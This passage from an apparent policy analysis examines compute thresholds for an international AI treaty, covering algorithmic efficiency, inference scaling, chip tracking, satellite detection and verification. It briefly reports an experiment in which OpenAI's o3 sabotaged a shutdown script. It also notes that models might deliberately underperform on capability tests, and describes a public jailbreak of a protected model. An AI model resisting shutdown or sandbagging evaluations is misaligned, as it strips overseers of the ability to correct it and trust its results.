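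GPT-5 does not fit this pattern. Epoch AI, the research group where Ho and Denain work, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the scale, 0.56 below GPT-5. On the average slope of the Llama families, a gain of 0.56 would take about 28 times as much compute. If Epoch is right, a limit set between the two models' training compute would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

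The main difference is that GPT-5 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the GPT-4 period, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on the ground that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a fair description then, but it no longer held in 2025.

Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between training compute and capability to be gradual. They also doubted that improvements after pre-training could let a model catch up with one pre-trained on vastly more compute. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress at the frontier nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. More compute still gives a better model when the methods stay the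 same, as the Llama families show. But a treaty that lasts several years has to apply the same compute limit to models built with different methods.

### Three estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) describes a 2024 study led by Ho as the standard source but gives a much higher estimate. A 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues gives an estimate between the two.

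| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models, leaving out distilled ones | About 6 times, range 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | All training, including post-training, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The middle estimate treats capability as k × log(compute) + b, where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods.

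1. The researchers measured k in each Llama family, where the methods stayed the same and only the compute changed. The average was 0.168.
2. They held k at that value and worked out b for each frontier model.
3. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times as much compute each year.

The wide range comes mostly from k. The Llama 2 models give a fourfold yearly gain, and the Llama 3.1 models give a twentyfold one. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. They also had to assume that better methods help equally at every scale, although gains might be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹.

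MIRI fitted a trend line to the models that set records for reaching a given capability with the least training compute. The slope measures how quickly developers can catch up, which is the relevant rate for a treaty meant to keep others from reproducing a dangerous model. But the line covers only about two years, and later developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, so some of the apparent saving may be compute that shifted from training to answering. Even so, Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2025 paper, appears to have accepted in an online exchange about the estimate that 3 times a year is too low a rate for catching up.

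The lowest estimate uses data from before reasoning models appeared, so it probably understates recent progress. Sixty times a year looks high for the reasons above. Six times a year is a reasonable planning figure, as long as drafters allow for it being too high or too low.

### What three years would do to a limit

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the same capability will take 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ FLOP after t years.

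| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time for 16 H100s to do the three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 11 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² | 18 days |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 8 hours |

The last column assumes that the chips run at full speed. The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If the compute needed for the capability falls sixfold a year, a group with 16 H100s could reproduce it within four years of today. The draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would keep the capability out of reach for about four years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and for little more than one year if it falls 60-fold.

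*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes the two effects separately. Large monitored clusters could produce dangerous models without crossing the limit, so governments would have to lower it. Small clusters outside the monitoring system would also become able to produce such models, so governments would have to monitor more of them. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to produce a dangerous model.

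A limit would still slow development. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year, and that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 if compute stayed fixed. At those rates, a year's progress would take nearly two years under a freeze on compute. Their range for algorithms alone is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the delay could be much longer or close to zero.

The limit might also speed up efficiency gains. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers a reason to use less compute beyond the cost of chips. If crossing the threshold only triggers paperwork, the extra incentive is probably small, since a cheaper training run already saves millions of dollars. A ban on exceeding the limit would create a much stronger incentive, because better methods would be the only legal way for developers to keep improving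 their models.

### Capability added after training

A developer can also make a model more capable by using more compute each time it answers a question, which is called inference scaling. The simplest way is to ask the model the same question many times. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten, and the user can recognise a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. The user runs the model 20 times instead of once, and the total training compute does not change.

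Repetition doesn't help if the model never succeeds, and it helps little if nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. It suits computer code, which the user can run, better than a plan for an experiment that would take months to carry out. Reasoning models instead write out long chains of intermediate steps. Developers can also connect a model to search engines and other software, or include whole books with the question. Hooker points out that a user could supply sensitive biological data in this way to a model that wasn't trained on any.

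*Training Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that such improvements, together with fine-tuning, can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. In the example above, a twentyfold gain would lower the requirement after three years at six times a year from 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP to 2.3 × 10²². *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses much more compute when answering. It also points out that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one addresses inference.

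Extra compute for each answer is expensive with millions of customers, but a government that wants one weapon design may be willing to pay for it. Such heavy use may need a large cluster, which Barnett notes monitors might already be watching. However, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful. Restricting inference would therefore mean monitoring far smaller machines and what people do on them, which Barnett considers much harder than restricting training.

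### Is efficiency the new MIRV?

Better algorithms, like MIRVs, increase what each counted unit can deliver. A Minuteman silo counted as one launcher whether its missile carried one warhead or three, just as 10²⁴ FLOP counts the same however much capability the developer gets from it. In both cases, a limit also increases the incentive to get more out of each permitted unit.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to control than MIRVs were, for several reasons. A new training method needs only a computer inside a building, so other states can't observe it as they could MIRV tests. Nobody knows how little compute a given capability could take, whereas throw-weight capped the number of warheads a missile could carry. The United States had to fit MIRVs one missile at a time, but a published algorithm can make every chip in the world more effective within weeks, including those in states outside the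 treaty. Crews could also remove warheads from missiles, while Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

START I dealt with MIRVs by attributing a set number of warheads to each type of missile. The nearest equivalent for AI is "effective compute", which multiplies the FLOP in a run by the efficiency of the methods. If a developer's methods were six times as efficient as those behind an agreed reference model, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would count as 6 × 10²⁴. Heim and Koessler considered this measure and advised regulators not to use it yet. The multiplier depends on which test measures performance, and nobody can calculate it before training ends. Checking it could also expose a company's trade secrets, whereas the Americans could count an SS-18 as ten warheads without Soviet officials revealing how the missile worked.

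### Lowering the limit

Negotiators could write a schedule into the agreement that lowers the limit each year to account for expected gains. SALT II included one small scheduled reduction in its ceiling on launchers and bombers. A schedule would avoid yearly negotiations, in which any party benefiting from a loose limit could block a change.

It is hard to choose how fast the limit should fall. Suppose it starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls sixfold a year. If efficiency actually improves threefold a year, the limit will be eight times too strict after three years. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, the limit will be about 19 times too loose. Even if sixfold is right, the limit after three years will be 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in less than two months. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, such a run would cost roughly $3,000. The rule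 would then apply to students and small firms, and inspectors would be unlikely to find everyone who broke it.

The EU can revise its threshold but has no schedule for doing so. Article 51(3) of the AI Act tells the European Commission to amend the figure of 10²⁵ FLOP when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. As Ansari notes, the Act contains no formula for this. It also isn't clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let smaller training runs produce equally capable models. But the Act is aimed at models that match the most advanced ones, and the growing compute used to train those each year is a reason to raise it. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ with periodic reviews.

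The Act's mention of hardware adds to the confusion. Heim and Koessler point out that a cheaper chip does not change what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do. It only lets more developers afford to train one. A regulator might raise the threshold to spare those developers the paperwork, but would be accepting more risk. Better defences could also justify a higher threshold, since a model that can find software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used it to fix them.

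Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically. Each year regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index that combined compute with other measures, such as tests for particular risks. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60 per cent of the median. Regulators would have a steady number of models to audit, including models already in use. The method would work badly as a ban, because it would catch the top tenth even if every model were harmless, and would miss most of the dangerous models if half were dangerous. Developers could also lower the cut-off by releasing large numbers of weak models.

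### Restricting efficiency research

If better algorithms make the compute limit less effective, governments could try to slow research on them. Barnett argues that some restriction on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. It would cover research that raises general capability or makes it possible to train a model across scattered clusters, and ideally no other research. Governments could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so a state that recruited many of them for a secret programme might have trouble hiding it.

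But researchers can move to countries that don't take part, and a state may refuse to open a classified laboratory to inspectors even if it is complying. The line between permitted and forbidden work would also be hard to draw, because a method that makes training more efficient works as well for medical models as for dangerous ones.

AI systems that can do AI research would cause a worse problem, because interviews with human researchers would miss much of the work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which AI systems improve the software that produces their successors, and each generation speeds up the next. If that feedback is strong enough, capability could rise very quickly without new chips. Forethought presents this as a possibility, and it is uncertain whether a shortage of chips for experiments would slow the process.

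### Testing models as well as counting FLOP

Capability tests could catch an efficient model that stayed below the compute limit, but Heim and Koessler's account of testing shows why they could not replace the limit. Testers can show that a model has an ability but cannot easily prove that it lacks one, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. A model might also underperform deliberately.

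Test results could still help governments decide when to revise a limit. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to see whether their scale would show a sudden acceleration in progress. With moderate noise in the data, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the pace had not changed, it raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. That is accurate enough to justify calling a meeting of the parties, but governments would not agree to cut their limits automatically on such evidence.

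Compute could instead serve only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose. They argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties, and that developers should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. The EU already regulates websites this way, requiring platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there to assess the risks they create.

The objection concerns models below the filter, which nobody examines. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would drop below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in about 25 months. If it falls sixfold a year, that would take about 15 months. Setting the filter lower would delay this, and Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about ten times for future improvements made after pre-training. For a domestic regulator who can revise the number, a filter is probably the best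 use of compute. An agreement meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing needs a ban, which requires a much larger margin or frequent revision.

### When should a limit end?

A compute limit holds back useful models along with dangerous ones, so the parties would also want to know when they could raise or abandon it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examines this question for an agreement among the NATO countries and China that caps training compute. None of the earlier treaties it surveys, including START I, the ABM Treaty and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, stated what achievement would end the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

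Finke grades possible conditions qualitatively, by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily the parties could verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
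| A state withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed date is easy to check but is unrelated to whether AI has become safer. The absence of incidents is only weak evidence that it has, because the models allowed under the limit are weaker than those the limit prevents. Someone who wanted to keep the agreement going could also stage an incident.

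Tying the limit to progress in safety comes closest to addressing the real concern, but the parties would have to say how much progress is enough. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Parties that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have raised the limit too early.

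Finke therefore recommends leaving the condition open at first. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation drafted the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the draft, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the parties would need to be able to respond if an outside state began to catch up. START I required six months' notice and New START three.

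The proposal gives the parties time to learn, but a state that wanted the limit to end could refuse to agree to either the conditions or the extension. Finke acknowledges that companies expecting a fixed limit to lapse would prepare for a burst of development when it did. The plan also deals mainly with raising the limit, while efficiency gains would require the parties to keep lowering it during the same five years. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls sixfold a year, it will take about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP after five years. A limit that never changed would have to start that low to keep the capability out of reach throughout the term, and one H100 could perform that much computation in about five months.

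## Checking a compute limit

To check a limit on training runs, inspectors must know where the AI chips are and what they are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three problems: making sure that chips in monitored data centres are used within the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored data centres, and finding chips that a government or company has hidden. The eight proposals they reviewed concentrate on monitored chips. Hidden chips get less attention, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for them to fail first as the limit falls.

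### Known chips and hidden chips

For chips that inspectors know about, governments have crude remedies that work at any limit. If the monitoring inside a data centre proves unreliable, the operator can cut the building's power. If chips go missing on the way from the factory, governments can halt production, because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A very low limit might one day make a secret chip factory worth building, since simpler chips would be enough to break the limit. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such a factory would still be larger than the data centres that inspectors would be looking for by then.

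No similar remedy exists for hidden chips, which are harder to detect in smaller clusters. Analysts identify data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment.

| Hidden cluster | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Very little, because few buildings of its size have cooling towers |
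| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled units on the roof or beside the building | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100s | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

A cluster of 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. The number of buildings to check grows as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

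If governments track every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow after the agreement begins, so inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. That gives states a reason to stockpile chips beforehand, and Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might do so. Barnett also warns that they may refuse to let rivals into military data centres.

### What a census of chips can show

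Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them and had located 15 per cent in data centres it could identify. The figures are probably in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about five million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total.

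Breaking a limit would take only a small share of the total. A thousandth of it, or about 20,000 H100s, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two months at full speed.

Of the 4.5 million that Epoch could not trace to a named company, it attributed 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and the rest to small or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Ownership is also a poor guide to location or use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and its Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips. One estimate that Epoch cites put those at more than 100,000 in 2024.

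The 15 per cent figure is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites in November 2025. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the located share at 46 per cent, with a range of 30 to 79. Epoch starts with the largest sites and relies on permits, company statements and commercial satellite images, so the compute it has not located is not necessarily hidden. Inspectors with access to company records would find much more of it, but not chips that an owner had lied about. Even if they located 99 per cent, the remaining 1 per cent would be about 200,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two months.

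Satellites can help check a compute limit without relying on the owner's honesty. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. They base this on one image classifier, which detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Epoch's researchers, however, can overlook obscure sites below 100 MW, and Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, has no obvious cooling fans outside. Intelligence agencies may do better. But an owner trying to hide a data centre can generate power on site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

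The table uses these detection limits to show how long the largest cluster that might escape notice would need, running at full speed, to reach the lowest and highest proposed ban thresholds and a figure between them.

| Evidence available | Largest cluster that might escape | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership records only | 1,000,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |
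| Satellites, owner hiding the site | 100,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| Satellites, owner not hiding it | 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 116 days | 3.2 years |

A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP looks checkable by satellite if nobody tries hard to hide, and perhaps even if somebody does, since inspectors would have months to find a cluster of 100,000 chips. At 10²⁴, a cluster too small for satellites to find could finish a forbidden run in little more than a day, so the ban would depend almost entirely on tracking chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips, partly because it doubts that anyone can reliably detect secret data centres. Methods for spreading one training run over many sites would weaken any rule based on cluster size, because several permitted clusters could together do the work of a forbidden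 one.

The satellite threshold is also a limit on power, so the compute it corresponds to depends on how efficient the chips are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power supply for computing, or about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents built from the same Huawei chips would draw about 21 MW and be easier to find than one built from H100s. The same amount of compute on chips more efficient than the H100 would draw less power and be harder to find.

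### Switching chips from inference to training

MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research notes that most chips that run finished models can also train new ones. A data centre declared for inference therefore has something like the upload potential of a missile with empty warhead places. In the AI Futures Project's example, the 5,000 chips that a company uses to develop new models would need about 230 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Adding the 70,000 chips that serve its customers would shorten this to about 15 days.

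Loading extra warheads onto submarines takes months, but chips with fast enough links between them can be switched to training mainly by loading different software, and the building looks the same from outside. A company that did this would have to cut off its customers, who would notice, but a government with its own reserve of chips would have no customers to cut off. Outsiders also lack a baseline for comparison, since Epoch cannot say whether the largest cloud companies use more of their compute for renting out, for their own research or for their own products.

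Scher and Thiergart think the most promising safeguard is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Inspectors might allow groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones leading out, which could carry text to customers but not support a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code, and the equipment needs only minor changes. The limit would have to be far tighter than the one in the American export rule of 2022, because DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that complied with that rule.

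Manufacturers could also design chips that cannot train models. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI thinks a determined state might still train on them. New designs also wouldn't affect the millions of chips already in use. According to Barnett, states could, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose all the income from those chips.

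### Which checks are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. It draws on interviews with 18 experts and considers states determined to hide violations. The table combines these layers with the measures from Scher and Thiergart.

| Check | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Inspectors count the chips in declared data centres, and cameras confirm that none leave | Possible at once, with access |
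| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report violations or answer inspectors' questions | Close to ready |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other's programme | In use, but hard for third parties to confirm |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The connections can carry answers but not a large training run | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Location signals | A chip replies to servers in known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be | Needs chips that resist tampering |
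| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Needs design and manufacture |
| Power meters and reruns | Meters show how hard the chips worked, and inspectors repeat some declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Security features in chips | The chip records its own activity | Some exist, but not secure enough against a state |

Location signals work because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply, because anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer from somewhere else.

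Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the checks they surveyed would need years of research. One exception was a secure processor fitted beside each existing chip to monitor it. They thought engineers could design and test a version of this in under two years. Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that a state could get round devices in or beside chips until researchers made substantial progress. MIRI's 2026 summary still treats secure chips and trusted hardware as subjects for research.

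The checks closest to being ready for use rely on people. They are also the easiest for an authoritarian government to defeat, because whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, according to Baker and colleagues.

Several of the technical checks would contribute to compute accounting, in which the operator declares what its chips did and inspectors assess whether the unexplained time is enough for a forbidden run. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm all but 300,000 of them (about 4 per cent), the unexplained hours would be enough for about 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed. That is the whole of MIRI's proposed limit but only 1 per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP limit, so a lower limit requires more complete accounts.

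Inspectors could test the declarations by repeating some of the work. If a company declares 1,000 jobs of equal size and lies about 50, inspectors who rerun 50 jobs at random have about a 93 per cent chance of picking at least one of the false ones. They would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak code or models, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to stop an operator from changing its account of its computing work later. Inspectors would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world as timed hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. A hash changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes. New START similarly made the host declare its warheads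 before the inspectors chose a missile. The proposed method covers only known data centres and doesn't search for hidden chips.

Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Their verification layers would suit a ban at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, but much of what MIRI's draft forbids is smaller than that.

### What monitoring reveals

The records that prove compliance would also interest a rival's intelligence service. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a US-Chinese agreement that requires each side to declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. To check a run, a monitor might ask how many chips it uses, how they are linked and how busy they are. The answers could show how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

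Even a series of reports confirming only that nothing was wrong could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. AI makes such inferences easier, and a rival can keep the data and analyse them again later with better systems.

Daley argues that these problems make each other worse, so better analysis can make agreement harder. A government that fears spying releases less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

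His precedent for the political part is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three. According to Daley, each government chose its number by how much doubt it was willing to accept, not by calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

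The argument about spying is strongest for monitoring inside data centres. Some of the spying Daley describes would happen anyway, since states already watch each other's power stations, hiring and publications, so an agreement is responsible only for what it adds. He asks for checks that separate the proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side see what inspectors collected and kept. Warhead detectors that displayed only whether an object had passed were an attempt at this. But a warhead test examines one object once, while monitoring a data centre would produce records continuously for years. Baker and colleagues propose to keep the analysis confidential, let both sides vet the devices and exempt small users. Daley thinks nobody has shown that such safeguards would hold up against a state.

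Daley also wants the parties to agree beforehand on how large a secret run the checks must detect, and how soon. Discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model is too late. He suggests holding joint technical trials before formal negotiations, as scientists did for the later ban on all nuclear tests. Their work took two decades, and he accepts that AI would not allow that long.

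### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole idea. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They make three main arguments:

- AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a phishing campaign at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory".
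- American courts would enforce an agreement against American companies, while the Chinese government would quietly ignore it.
- China is behind in models and chips, so a slowdown would help it catch up.

They propose that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise, and develop AI as fast as possible. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing most of the verification argument, based on a conversation with one of the authors.

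The proposals for verification came earlier, but they answer the first argument fairly well. Chips can be counted, and Baker and colleagues would check which models, data and code ran on large groups of them, without trying to tell a legal brief from a phishing message. Dodge and Hochberg say that secret commercial models make effective verification impossible. Baker and colleagues think confidential methods could work after more research, though neither side can yet point to a working system.

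The argument about cheating is harder to answer. An American company that broke the rules would face courts, journalists and its own staff, and the checks that depend on staff would work less well in China. Inspectors and cameras depend less on local law. Dodge and Hochberg support their case with leaks in today's export controls, such as restricted chips rented through cloud services and a fraud case in Singapore over servers that allegedly contained such chips. But their policy requires governments to close those leaks, and a government that could track chips well enough to deny them to China could also track them for a treaty, although export controls, unlike a treaty, don't need China's consent.

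Scher and Thiergart partly agree with them, writing that an international agreement might be unnecessary, at least for a time, if export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, because Washington could then control the most advanced AI through domestic law. That would still require Washington to restrain its own companies, which Dodge and Hochberg do not want. Yet Dodge and Hochberg also cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been instructed to allow the shutdown. They call it "incredibly important" to control the spread of such capability, but denying chips to China would not make an American model easier to control.

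Daley accepts that a country expecting a lasting, decisive lead would have little reason to join even his limited agreement. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over the main inputs to AI will lose half its strength in five to ten years. Inspectors cannot settle whether a lead of that length would be decisive, because that is a judgement about how AI will develop.
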